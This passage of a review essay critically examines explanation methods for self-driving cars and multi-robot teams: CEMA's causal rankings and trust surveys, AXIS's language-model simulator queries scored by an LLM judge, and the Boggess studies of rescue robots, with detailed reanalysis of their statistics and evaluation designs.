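Quillien and Lucas also tested a less obvious prediction. Players drew from three urns, which held 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls out of 20, and needed two coloured balls to win. When a player drew three coloured balls, participants gave the draw from the 10-ball urn the highest causal rating (6.52 out of 9, against 5.52 for the 1-ball urn and 5.12 for the 19-ball urn). When the ball from the 19-ball urn was black and the other two were coloured, participants rated the draw from the 1-ball urn above the draw from the 10-ball urn, 7.65 to 6.36. The model's scores correlated at 0.99 with the five average ratings, compared with 0.25 for a version that ignored what had actually happened.

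Other evidence is more mixed. In a further game, a rival model based on whether each cause was necessary and sufficient matched the average ratings better (0.98 against 0.80), though the two models fitted individual ratings about equally well. In a later test, reported in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, including Quillien, taught 47 students how four hormones affect one another in mice and asked which hormones were responsible for another in particular animals. The fitted model's correlation with the average judgments was about 0.95, but its average correlation with each student's judgments was only 0.73. It also gave too little credit to the first hormone in a chain when all four were present. If passengers judge traffic in the same way, the model may undervalue the vehicle that set off a series of reactions. More fundamentally,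 *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* notes that some scholars think causal and counterfactual judgments can differ.

CEMA follows the model only loosely. It keeps everything up to the rewind point and then resamples the other vehicles' behaviour, giving no extra weight to what they actually did next. In this respect it resembles the version that reached only 0.25 in the urn game.

The rarity of a behaviour also affects a regression weight less than it affects a correlation. Suppose vehicle 1 slowed in only 10 of the 100 futures and the car responded at the same rates as before. The weight would still be 4.4, but the correlation would fall from 0.79 to 0.62. Gyevnar and colleagues increased the smoothing until the predicted paths were almost equally likely, and the weights hardly changed. They present this as robustness to poor predictions. It also suggests that rarity has little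 effect on CEMA's ranking, although it strongly affected which causes people chose in the urn games.

### The lane change, from numbers to words

In the first test scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right at a junction. The passenger sees on a display that the car is about to move left, and asks why.

Among the rewards, time to the goal differs most between the futures with and without the lane change, so CEMA answers, "It will decrease the time to goal." When the passenger asks why, CEMA turns to mechanisms and replies, "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us." Asked why again, it adds that vehicle 1 will brake and turn right. The passenger then asks what would have happened if vehicle 1 hadn't changed lanes earlier. CEMA looks for a simulated future in which vehicle 1 didn't change lanes, checks what the passenger's car did there, and answers, "We would've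 gone straight."

These sentences are easy to follow and each has a traceable source, but they leave out every number. The passenger doesn't learn whether the lane change saves one second or twenty, or how reliably the car goes straight when vehicle 1 stays in its lane. "We would've gone straight" is a forecast from an earlier moment, not a strict counterfactual, though it sounds like a fact about this trip.

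"Slower than us" may also reverse cause and effect. CEMA averages relative speed from the start of the lane change onwards, and a car that has pulled out to overtake speeds up, which makes vehicle 1 slower by comparison. Vehicle 1's lower relative speed can therefore correlate with lane changes partly because the lane changes produce it. Braking by vehicle 1 is less affected by this problem, so "vehicle 1 is slowing down", which CEMA uses in another dialogue about the same scene, is the safer answer.

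The loss of uncertainty matters more when the question is about safety. In another scenario, the car enters a junction without giving way, and the passenger asks whether this could have caused a collision. CEMA's answer is "A collision would not have occurred." Even if none of the 100 simulated futures contained a crash, the risk could still be as high as about 3%, and that assumes the simulator predicts other drivers correctly. "None of the simulations ended in a collision" would be closer to the finding.

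Gyevnar and colleagues judged CEMA's answers correct in all four scenarios because the answers agreed with experts' explanations. The experts had developed IGP2, and some had also worked on CEMA, so they knew how the planner works but were not independent. CEMA also identified the same main causes when the researchers added traffic, up to 20 vehicles and 180 features in the lane-change scene.

GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, was also tested as an alternative to CEMA, using written descriptions of the scenes. It explained two scenarios correctly and failed on the other two. For the lane change, it first suggested that the car was avoiding a collision. Many passengers would find that convincing, but CEMA's analysis ranked time to the goal as the top cause.

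### Writing explanations and rating them

For the first survey, Gyevnar and colleagues recruited 54 people in the United States, who watched short animations of traffic from above. The researchers told participants where the self-driving car was going and asked them to describe what it did, explain why, say what had influenced it, and suggest changes to the scene that would make it act differently. The answers went into HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), a public dataset of 1,308 explanations of 14 scenarios, with at least five annotations each. From the 382 usable explanations of the four test scenarios, the researchers chose 25 per scenario, all rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality, and corrected obvious typing errors.

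They compared CEMA with laypeople because they knew of no public, reproducible method for explaining self-driving cars that would allow a meaningful comparison, and because GPT-3.5's replies were too inconsistent. They also wanted explanations that passengers could understand with little effort, and thought complex expert explanations would probably work less well for this.

This is a reasonable baseline for readability, and choosing the best lay explanations made it harder to match. It is a weak baseline for fidelity because the writers saw only an animation and had to guess the planner's predictions and rewards. People could give high ratings to an explanation that cites a near miss, even if that was not why the planner acted.

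In the second survey, 200 other people each watched two of the four scenarios. For each scenario, they rated ten explanations from a pool of 30, five of them by CEMA, on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well they explained the car's actions. For about half the participants, the researchers set CEMA's explanations in bold and said that the car had generated them.

The main text reports an average rating of 3.31 (standard error 0.08), with human-written explanations rated 0.16 lower (standard error 0.08, p = 0.21), and a further 0.22 lower (standard error 0.08, p < 0.05) when CEMA's were not in bold. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that CEMA did significantly better when participants didn't know which explanations were its own.

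The appendix does not support this. An estimate of −0.16 with a standard error of 0.08 has a t value of −1.98, which corresponds to a p-value just under 0.05. The printed 0.21 comes from a different test, of whether the type of explanation makes a difference overall. The estimate of −0.16 applies only when CEMA's explanations were in bold. The −0.22 is not about human-written explanations at all: given how the researchers coded the variables, it is the drop in CEMA's own ratings when the bold type was absent. Adding up the coefficients, including an interaction of 0.17 (standard error 0.11) that appears only in the appendix, gives these ratings for people with no experience of automated driving:

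| | CEMA's explanations | Human-written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| Nothing in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Participants rated CEMA's explanations slightly higher than the human-written ones when they knew which came from the car. When they didn't know, the ratings were about the same, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.14 to +0.17. The label may have caused the higher ratings, but the interaction is too uncertain to be sure. The general claim that people liked CEMA's explanations about as much as good lay ones therefore holds. Ratings varied far more between individual explanations than between the two sources. The averages for the 30 explanations of the lane change ranged from 1.80 to 4.11.

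### Higher trust, in whom and for what?

The same 200 people rated nine statements about self-driving cars in general, such as "I feel safe relying on a self-driving car." About half did so before seeing any explanations and the rest afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the group that answered afterwards (standard error 0.05, p < 0.05), again on a scale from 1 to 5.

That standard error is probably too small. Each person gave nine answers, and the statistical model has no term for how trusting each person is in general. If answers from the same person had a leftover correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would rise to about 0.07 and the result would no longer be significant. Answers to similar questions about trust usually correlate more strongly than that.

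The analysis also seems to have counted agreement with "I am wary of self-driving cars" as trust, since the nine differences average to the reported 0.11 only if that item is not reverse-scored. Reverse-scoring it would raise the difference to about 0.12.

Even a reliable difference in trust between the two groups would not show that CEMA's explanations caused it, because the people who answered after reading had also read human-written explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that participants who rated CEMA's explanations higher also trusted the cars more (0.35, standard error 0.15), while ratings of human-written explanations were only weakly associated with trust (0.12, standard error 0.15). But about half the participants answered the trust questions before they read anything, so the explanations can't have affected their answers. People who already trust self-driving cars may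 rate the cars' explanations more highly. Trust was also higher among participants who had used automated driving before (0.33, standard error 0.05), an association three times as large as the difference between the two groups.

Neither measure tests comprehension. Someone who has just watched the lane change can rate "it will decrease the time to goal" highly without learning anything from it. The largest difference on the trust scales was in agreement that self-driving cars' decisions are predictable, which averaged 3.10 before the explanations and 3.33 after. Understanding the cars should strengthen this belief, but participants never had to predict a decision, so their confidence may have risen without any gain in accuracy.

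The researchers already had the material for a better test. The writing survey had asked people which changes to the scene would make the car act differently. The researchers could have asked readers of CEMA's answers the same kind of question and checked their responses against CEMA's simulations.

More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the car too little before. Several participants wrote that they would like the cars to drive more cautiously. Gyevnar and colleagues say explanations have to overcome this wariness when the car makes an efficient but less safe decision. If the decision is less safe, the passenger is right to be wary, and an explanation that persuades her otherwise leaves her worse off. None of the four animations showed the car misjudging another driver, so the survey could not test whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a car that deserved less.

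Gyevnar (2024), in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, accepts much of this. Gyevnar lists three tasks: finding the relevant causes, giving explanations that address the user's concerns, and measuring the effect on trust with the people who will use the system. CEMA had mostly dealt with the first. Gyevnar also sets a different goal for trust, that people should know when to rely on a system and when not to, and proposes a language model that keeps track of what the user has heard and asks how much they trust the car. The group's next system, AXIS, did include a language model, but used it to choose which simulations to run.

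## A language model that questions a simulator: the AXIS system

Whatever the passenger asks, CEMA resamples 100 futures of the traffic and uses a regression to rank the causes. In AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), the group's next system, a language model decides what to simulate. It changes something in the scene, reads what happened, and after a few rounds writes the answer itself. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes AXIS for any group of agents that has a simulator, and tests it on self-driving cars.

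Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) posted a first version under the same title in May 2025, with the same main results. The final version appeared a year later at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. For both versions, the researchers had another language model score the explanations and did not test them on people. AXIS therefore raises the questions of whether a language model can report a simulation faithfully and whether one can stand in for a human reader.

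### Turning a drive into text

The program first converts the recorded drive to text. For each vehicle, it lists the position and speed at every third time step and names the longer manoeuvres, such as following the lane or stopping. In one published example, a car slows from 9.9 metres per second to 0, which the program describes as giving way from step 73 to step 120 (about 2.4 seconds) and then stopping.

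A language model can use these names more easily than columns of numbers, but each name is also an interpretation of those numbers. "Giving way", for example, describes braking and also gives a reason for it. The program picks a name by checking how the recorded movement starts and ends. It has no access to other drivers' plans, so the names it gives their movements are guesses at their intentions. The language model reads these guesses before it has run any simulations.

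The model also receives the passenger's question and a choice of four queries:

- *Add* puts a new vehicle into the scene, with a starting point and a destination.
- *Remove* takes a vehicle out from the start of the simulation.
- *What-if* makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given step.
- *What* looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given step.

In each round the model picks one query and the simulator runs it. The program prints the new movements along with the car's rewards, such as its time to the goal, and the model drafts an explanation. The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the model answers that nothing more is needed. The model then writes a final explanation from the whole history. The prompts include instructions to leave out raw numbers and road and lane identifiers, and to refer to causal relationships.

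### One question through the loop

The published example uses the lane-change scene from the CEMA study, where vehicle 1 cuts in front of the passenger's car (vehicle 0) and slows down. The passenger asks why the car moved left, and the language model queries the simulator four times.

| Query | What the simulator returned | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| What was vehicle 1 doing at step 40? | It was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into the car's lane |
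| Remove vehicle 1 | The car stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1's presence |
| What if the car had followed its lane from step 40? | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying would have reduced safety, separation and efficiency |
| What was vehicle 2 doing at step 60? | It was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence on the decision |

The final answer is that the car moved left because vehicle 1's earlier lane change had blocked its path and slowed it down.

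Removing vehicle 1 shows that it mattered, but also removes everything it did, including cutting in and braking. To isolate the effect of cutting in, the model would have to keep vehicle 1 in the scene and make it stay in its lane. The printed trace has no such run. Another published answer, generated by DeepSeek-V3, includes one in which vehicle 1 didn't merge and the car drove on smoothly without changing lanes.

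There is even less evidence for the claim about vehicle 2. Looking up what a vehicle was doing doesn't test whether it made a difference, since a car waiting at a junction can make others slow down just by being there. One simulation run without vehicle 2 would have tested this. The claim is probably true, but it is worded just like the claims the model tested, so readers can't tell that this one wasn't.

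The simulator seems to have helped. Given the same record but no simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and made space for the car to change lanes, which is the reverse of what happened. With AXIS, it identified vehicle 1's actions as the main cause and wrote that the car avoided slowing down.

It also wrote that the car was avoiding "a potential conflict with vehicle 1", and two of the other models wrote something similar. In the CEMA study, GPT-3.5 had written that the car in this scene was avoiding a collision, which the researchers counted as a failure. "Conflict" is vaguer, and a passenger could take it to mean a near miss. Gyevnár and colleagues count these answers as citing correct causes, although their own expert description of the scene mentions only that vehicle 1 would have slowed the car down.

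### What a run can settle

If the language model removes vehicle 1 and the simulated car stays in its lane, that is how the car's policy behaves in the simulator. The language model can misreport this result but can't change it. Whether the result holds on a real road depends on how well the simulator predicts the other drivers, which Gyevnár and colleagues state as the method's main assumption.

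The algorithm runs one simulation per query. If a driver would give way nine times in ten, a single run shows only one of the two outcomes. CEMA, by contrast, could count how many of its 100 futures contained a lane change. The result, like CEMA's answers, is a forecast from an earlier moment rather than a strict counterfactual.

AXIS also doesn't calculate a ranking of causes. Gyevnár and colleagues base it on the same psychological model as CEMA, but the program never measures how strongly each cause correlates with the outcome. Instead, the language model chooses which cause to put first, using at most ten cases that it selected itself.

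That makes the choice of queries important, and the models sometimes chose badly. In the seventh round, Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta, often removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier queries and then based its explanation on that run alone. Scores dropped, then mostly recovered in the next round. Models with up to 7 billion parameters were useless because they only copied text from the prompt.

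Most models relied on removals and what-ifs, the most informative queries, but DeepSeek-V3 did not. Its explanations got the lowest correctness score of the five models that used AXIS. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that it failed to understand the causal relationships. However, DeepSeek-V3 also had the lowest score without the simulator, and its score rose by 0.55 points with AXIS, a larger gain than three of the other models had. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how much the choice of queries matters.

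The worst failures came when another driver behaved oddly. In one scene, vehicle 1 stops at a junction as if to give way, then drives on and collides with the passenger's car, which has already begun to turn. When asked about scenes like this, the models mostly ignored the strange behaviour and wrote about the passenger's car. Investigating a crash requires simulations in which a vehicle is forced to act irrationally, but the models never ran one, apparently because they treated every driver as following the rules.

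The models also struggled with hidden vehicles. In three scenes, the car reacts to a vehicle that it can't see but can infer from what others do, such as when a driver with priority stops for no visible reason. A model could test such an inference by using the *add* query to place a vehicle behind the building. Although the prompts included a warning that hidden vehicles might be present, the models either missed the hidden cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden. The five models date from December 2024 to April 2025, and newer ones may do better.

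### Ten scenes and no readers

The evaluation covers ten traffic scenes with up to five vehicles each. Five show ordinary driving, two have a driver who behaves irrationally, and three have a hidden vehicle. Each scene comes with one to three questions, 22 in all. Five language models answered every question twice, once from the printed record alone and once with AXIS. (The text lists one of the five as OpenAI's o1, but the results table has o4-mini.)

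The judge was Claude 3.5, a language model from Anthropic that wrote none of the explanations. It scored them in three ways:

- For preference, it rated how far it agreed that an explanation was detailed, satisfying and complete, and helped it judge when to trust the car.
- For perceived correctness, it compared the explanation with an expert's description of the scene, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- For prediction, it picked the car's destination and next manoeuvre from four options each.

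The final paper marks all three of these measures as requiring a user study, but uses the judge for all three. It adds no human participants, and its results table has the same numbers as the first version's. The changes are mostly to the framing. The final paper adds the user's question to the formal definition of the problem, includes an answer written without the simulator, and describes the failures with odd and hidden drivers. Its abstract now claims "comparable" accuracy in predicting the next manoeuvre, instead of "improved or comparable". Both versions leave a study with people to future work.

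Each cell in the table below gives the result without the simulator, then the result with AXIS. The counts follow from the published accuracies and the 22 questions.

| Model | Preference (1–5) | Correctness (1–5) | Destinations right, of 22 | Manoeuvres right, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
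| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS improved correctness by at least 7.7% for every model, and destination prediction by 23% for four of the five. Both figures are relative changes. The 23% amounts to three more right answers out of 22, and these answers are not independent because questions about the same scene share a destination. The correctness gains range from 0.23 to 0.64 points, while the scores have standard errors of 0.22 to 0.34. The 7.7% minimum is slightly too high, because DeepSeek-R1's rise from 3.73 to 4.00 is 7.2%.

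These comparisons all use explanations written without the simulator as the baseline. The researchers also tested the judge with no explanation, to see whether explanations help at all. Without one, the judge got 56% of destinations and 53% of manoeuvres right. Averaged over the five models, explanations written without the simulator gave 52% and 53%, so they didn't help. AXIS explanations gave 65% and 57%, a useful gain for destinations and perhaps none for manoeuvres.

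AXIS also had an advantage because the researchers picked its best explanation from multiple drafts, while the baseline had only one. The model drafts an explanation in every round, and the table reports the one that the judge itself scored highest for preference and correctness. A passenger would get the final draft, even if the judge had scored an earlier one higher.

The appendix of the first version gives each scene's scores averaged over all rounds, which allows a rough check. When scenes are weighted by their number of questions, correctness rises by 0.67 points for DeepSeek-V3, 0.26 for o4-mini, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama, and falls by 0.07 for DeepSeek-R1. These averages may understate the gains, because they include early drafts that the model wrote after only one or two queries. The destination results improve more consistently, by roughly 7 to 19 percentage points across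 all five models.

The researchers also tuned the prompts on three of the ten scenes they used in the evaluation, with the same judge. They took five ingredients (the road layout, positions and speeds, accelerations and steering, the named manoeuvres, and an instruction about style) and calculated each one's Shapley value, which measures its average contribution to the judge's correctness score. The named manoeuvres helped both models they tried. GPT-4.1 did better with more complex wording, and Llama did better when told to be brief.

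"Perceived correctness" is closer to fidelity than to a reader's impression, despite its name, because the judge is given an expert's answer for comparison. The judge still doesn't check the explanation against the simulations, so an untested claim loses no marks if it agrees with the expert. The expert's answer can also be wrong. In the first scene, the car changes lanes to the right, but the description in the first version's appendix has it changing to the left. A judge that relied on this description would mark down a correct explanation.

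A middling score also doesn't guarantee that an explanation includes the main cause. For the collision scene, AXIS explanations averaged between 3.1 and 3.7, depending on the model, on a scale where 3 means partially correct and 4 means mostly correct.

### A reader that has the coordinates

Gyevnár and colleagues point out that user studies are expensive and hard to control. Using a model as the judge let them score several hundred drafts quickly. The model also keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can give it the same scene with one explanation, with another, and with none. People remember a scene they have already seen, so a user study needs a separate group for each condition. Other researchers can repeat the scoring with the same prompts for as long as the provider keeps the model available.

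The judge in this study, however, knew far more about the traffic than a passenger would. For every measure, it received the explanation along with a printed record of the scene, including the positions and speeds of the vehicles. That record is probably why it could pick the right destination 56% of the time without any explanation, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. With less information, a passenger might learn more from an explanation than the judge did, or might fail to follow it, and we can't tell which from the judge's score.

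The judge also probably read the explanations differently from how people would. When Gyevnár and colleagues looked into the low preference scores, they found that the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out raw data such as exact times and distances. They note that people may well find such details superfluous. The prompts had also told the models to leave raw data out, so the judge was penalising them for following instructions.

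The researchers interpret the judge's results inconsistently. They attribute its low preference scores to a bias that people would not share, but when its predictions got worse after it read the longer explanations from o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, they compare it to people who have too much to take in. Either interpretation could be right, but there is no way to know when the judge resembles a person without testing human readers.

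The language model's stated reasons are weak evidence too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, reviews studies in which asking a judge for its reasoning brought its scores closer to people's. None of those studies checked whether the stated reasoning produced the score. The critique also warns that a model's output tends to look plausible even when it is wrong.

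Few studies compare a model's answers with what people understood. The study closest to the AXIS evaluation is *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It asked GPT-4o, a Mistral model and human participants to predict which of two iris species a classifier would assign to a flower. Participants saw one of two kinds of explanation or none, then rated statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process."

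Wang and colleagues conclude that the models assessed explanations effectively on the rating statements but are not yet good enough to replace human judges. The positive result is limited because ratings measure perceived quality, not comprehension. It is also in tension with AXIS, whose researchers trusted the judge's preference ratings least. The iris measurements are a standard textbook example that almost certainly appeared in both models' training data, so even in this study the models had information that a lay reader would lack.

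Other comparisons concern how easy a text looks to read. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares readability formulas and language models with people's judgments of how readable plain-language summaries are. It then uses language models to rate ten collections of summaries, and finds that some collections meant for the public are about as hard to read as others meant for experts. That is a helpful warning before a study with people, but readability doesn't measure whether a reader would draw the right conclusion from even a simple sentence like "Vehicle 2 had no influence on the decision."

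A model is an even more doubtful substitute when an explanation has to serve several kinds of reader. A developer might ask one to answer first as a nervous passenger and then as a safety inspector. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review the use of language models to simulate people in social research. They warn that the simulated people can drift towards an average persona, and that giving them different initial profiles doesn't ensure that they behave differently. Their review covers simulated societies rather than readers of explanations, but the same drift would hide the differences between groups of readers that a developer wanted to find.

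A newer judge wouldn't solve this, because it would be even less like a puzzled passenger. It might catch more errors in an explanation and so be a better check of fidelity.

The prediction task could be much better, whoever takes it, if it asked what the car would do in a changed situation. In a project called CHIVE, Anthropic (2026) judges explanations of a language model's behaviour by whether they help predict what the model will do when the input changes. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. In AXIS, a reader told that vehicle 1's lane change blocked the path could say what the car would have done if vehicle 1 had stayed in its lane, or if vehicle 2 had not been there. The researchers could then check the answers by running both cases in the simulator AXIS already has.

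Researchers could give that test to a language model first, without the printed record. If it gets the answers wrong, they probably need to rewrite the explanation before recruiting participants. They still have to test people even if the model answers correctly.

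## Rescue robots and negotiation games: studies that scored what people understood

Every question in the AXIS study's prediction task had a right answer, but only a language model answered them. Three groups of researchers had already shown people explanations of multi-agent behaviour between 2022 and 2024. One group asked questions with right and wrong answers. The others asked which of two explanations was more helpful, or whether an explanation had changed people's opinions.

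### A rescue team on one chart

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses simulated robots that had learned by trial and error to carry out missions together. In its running example, a drone and two ground vehicles share a small grid with a victim, a fire and an obstacle. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and one ground vehicle, removing the obstacle requires both ground vehicles, and any robot can fight the fire.

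The program that explains the team samples many runs without examining the robots' policy. It reduces each moment to yes-or-no features the user chose, such as whether the drone has detected the victim, and counts how often each combination of features and actions leads to the next. With three robots and six features, this gives a map of 63 states and 577 transitions.

Such a map is unreadable, so the program finds the most probable route from the start to the end of the mission. It keeps only the moments when a robot finishes a task and shows them in a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each step. In the example, the drone and ground vehicle 2 rescue the victim, then the two ground vehicles remove the obstacle, then the drone puts out the fire.

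The chart doesn't show how probable the route is. The route has eight states, joined by seven steps. If each step had a probability of 0.8, the robots would follow the exact route in only about 21% of missions, although they might finish the tasks in the same order by other routes.

A single route also can't show which robots a task needs. A reader of this chart could easily conclude that the rescue needs ground vehicle 2, when ground vehicle 1 would do just as well. One question in the study asked which robots "are required to remove obstacle B". In the running example, the chart wouldn't mislead a reader on this question, because removing the obstacle does take both ground vehicles. But it could mislead a reader who was asked the same question about rescuing the victim.

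### "When", "why not" and "what"

The program also answers three kinds of question in words. To answer "When does the drone rescue the victim?", it sorts the states into those where the drone rescued the victim at least once and those where it never did. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logic, then finds a short formula that is true of the first set and false of the second. A template turns the formula into a sentence.

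On its own, this procedure picks up accidental differences. The baseline version's explanation was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground vehicle 1 either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. This explanation omitted the drone's need for a partner.

Boggess and colleagues therefore added a filter. A developer tells the program which robots, features and joint actions matter for each task, and the program ignores the rest. In an example from the study, the answer becomes that robot III rescues the victim when it detects the victim and so does robot I or robot II. The filter also saves time. The program failed to answer within an hour for four rescue robots without the filter, but took about four seconds to answer for 19 warehouse robots with it.

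"Why not" questions concern one situation. The program compares it with the situations where the robots do perform the action and reports the difference. For example, it may report that two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither detects it. For "what" questions, it gives the most frequent relevant action: "Robot III is most likely to move when it does not detect victim A."

These answers all describe the policy without establishing causes, because the program never overrides a robot's action to see what changes. Suppose low batteries kept both robots away from the obstacle, and the user hadn't listed battery level as a feature. The robots would also fail to detect the obstacle, and the program would give that failure as the reason. The one causal fact in the filtered answers, that a rescue takes two robots, comes from the developer, not the runs.

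The phrase "rescues the victim when" also overstates the finding, because it sounds like a rule. The analysis counts a state as one where the drone rescues the victim even if the drone did so there only once. In the paper's example of a "what" answer, the drone may rescue the victim, move or wait after it detects the victim. "Can rescue" would be more accurate.

### What 116 people could answer

Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people through university mailing lists, most of them aged 18 to 24, and paid a bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered two questions with the chart and two with an animation of the same route, then six with the filtered sentences and six with the unfiltered ones. The questions were different for each version. A typical question, shown with the explanation and a new map, was "Based on the explanation, does robot III rescue victim A in the above map?"

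With the chart, people got 1.8 of 2 questions right on average, compared with 0.9 for the animation. With the filtered sentences, they got 5.2 of 6, compared with 2.3 for the unfiltered ones. Boggess and colleagues describe their tests as paired, but the reported degrees of freedom (462 and 1,390) fit an analysis that treats every answer as a separate observation. The gaps are large enough to remain significant if this is corrected. Calculated per person, the 2.9-question gap is still more than 11 standard errors.

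The unfiltered sentences seem to have been useless. In the published samples, the possible answers to "when" and "why not" questions are only yes and no, while "what" questions have five actions and "I don't know". Someone who guessed at random, but never chose "I don't know", would get about 2.4 of 6 right, slightly more than people got with the unfiltered sentences. The study therefore comes close to comparing a good explanation with no explanation.

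This is evidence of comprehension, because readers had to apply a sentence to a map they hadn't seen. It doesn't show that the sentence is faithful to the analysis, because the answer key is based on the sentence. A reader who says that robot III rescues the victim is marked correct, even though the analysis found only that it sometimes does.

### Why the robots can't follow your plan

A user who has seen the chart may want the robots to do things differently. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) let the user propose a plan, and their method explains why the robots won't carry it out. The plan, which is the foil in Miller's terms, need not specify every task.

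In their example, the robots plan for robots II and III to fight the fire, then robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robots I and III to rescue the victim. The user asks for a different order, in which the obstacle is removed first, then robot I rescues the victim alone, and the fire is fought last.

The program translates this into a logical formula and searches its map of the policy for a path that satisfies it. If it finds none, it simulates ten more runs, starting from the states that best fit the user's plan, and searches again. If there is still no path, it finds the first task that fails and compares the states where robots have completed that task with the others. It then writes a sentence, in this case saying that "fighting the fire must be completed before removing the obstacle".

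It then makes the smallest change that fixes this problem and checks the plan again. The revised plan still fails, because robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. Once the program fixes that too, a path exists, so it stops and gives the user both reasons.

These reasons also describe what the robots did. "Must be completed before" fits two situations. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, in which case no order from the user will help. Or the robots may have learned to fight fires first without needing to, in which case a developer could retrain them. To tell these apart, someone would have to make the robots go to the obstacle first and see whether they can remove it.

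"Cannot" is also a strong word for something that didn't happen in a sample. If the robots would follow the user's order one time in twenty, ten extra runs would miss it about 60% of the time, even if they all started from the right place. Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is infeasible only with high probability, given enough runs, but the sentence omits this.

They recruited 88 people for the user study, again through university mailing lists. Each participant saw the robots' plan, a rejected plan and the reasons for rejecting it, then had to say whether a third plan would work. The baseline came from a method for single agents, which gave only the first reason and sometimes missed the need for cooperation.

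With the full explanations, people got 3.1 of 4 questions right, compared with 0.6 for the baseline. The published example shows why the gap is so large. In the third plan, the robots fight the fire first, but robot I again rescues the victim alone. A reader who knows only about the fire would reasonably expect this plan to work. Boggess and colleagues say that nobody could answer correctly without the second reason.

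So the study compared more information with less, and it provides little evidence about wording. Still, people in the baseline scored only 0.6 out of 4, far below the 2 that guessing between yes and no would give. Some of them may have chosen "not sure", which the scores don't separate from wrong answers. Others probably assumed that they had all the reasons and drew a sensible conclusion from half of them, like the manager who learned that she could switch off either agent and switched off both.

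### Scores and ratings disagree

In both studies, people also rated each version on seven statements, such as that the explanations were satisfying or helped them understand how the robots complete the mission. One statement was that the explanations were "actionable", which here meant that they helped people know how to answer the questions. It didn't test whether people would make better decisions about the robots.

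| Comparison | Correct answers | Ratings with a reported significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chart or animation (2022) | 1.8 or 0.9 of 2 | 1 of 7 |
| Filtered or unfiltered sentences (2022) | 5.2 or 2.3 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| All reasons or the first reason only (2023) | 3.1 or 0.6 of 4 | 4 of 7 |

People got twice as many answers right with the chart as with the animation, but on average they didn't rate the chart higher for helping them understand. The only significant difference in the ratings was that they found the chart more complete. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move. Someone who used ratings to choose between the two formats could easily have picked the animation.

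In the 2023 study, scores differed by a factor of five, but ratings barely differed. The evidence for a difference in ratings is weaker than Boggess and colleagues report. They call the differences in ratings of understanding and detail significant, but the test statistic they give for both (Z = −1.6) corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11.

The completeness rating is the most informative. Participants rated whether the explanations gave "all the needed information to answer the questions". The baseline explanations didn't, yet participants didn't rate them significantly lower. Boggess and colleagues point out that participants didn't know how many failures a plan contained. In general, readers can't see what an explanation leaves out, so asking them whether it is complete won't reveal an omission.

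Ratings did agree with scores for the filtered and unfiltered sentences. The unfiltered ones contain conditions about fires and obstacles that readers can see are irrelevant to the question.

### "Must" and "may"

The group's later work deals with robots that act on their own local observations, without a shared clock. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) replaces the chart with a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows show which tasks had to come before which. If robot 1 did task A and then C, and robot 2 did B, the diagram has an arrow from A to C but none between B and C, because the records don't show whether B came before C.

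The program's sentences reflect this by using "must" for a task with a known place in the order and "may" for one without, as in "task B *may* need to be completed". This improves on the earlier templates, which had no word for uncertainty. But a reader could think "may" means that B is sometimes necessary, when it means that the records don't give the order. "We don't know whether B has to come first" would be plainer.

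The new templates can also sound too certain. To describe what the agents do after task C, the program collects every task that directly followed C in any of the simulated runs and reports them all. As published, the algorithm uses the same wording, "are completed", for a task that came next in one run out of a hundred as for a task that came next every time. Boggess and colleagues report that the new summaries and answers again improved people's scores and ratings in two user studies. The method still describes the policy and involves no interventions.

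### The medic and the engineer

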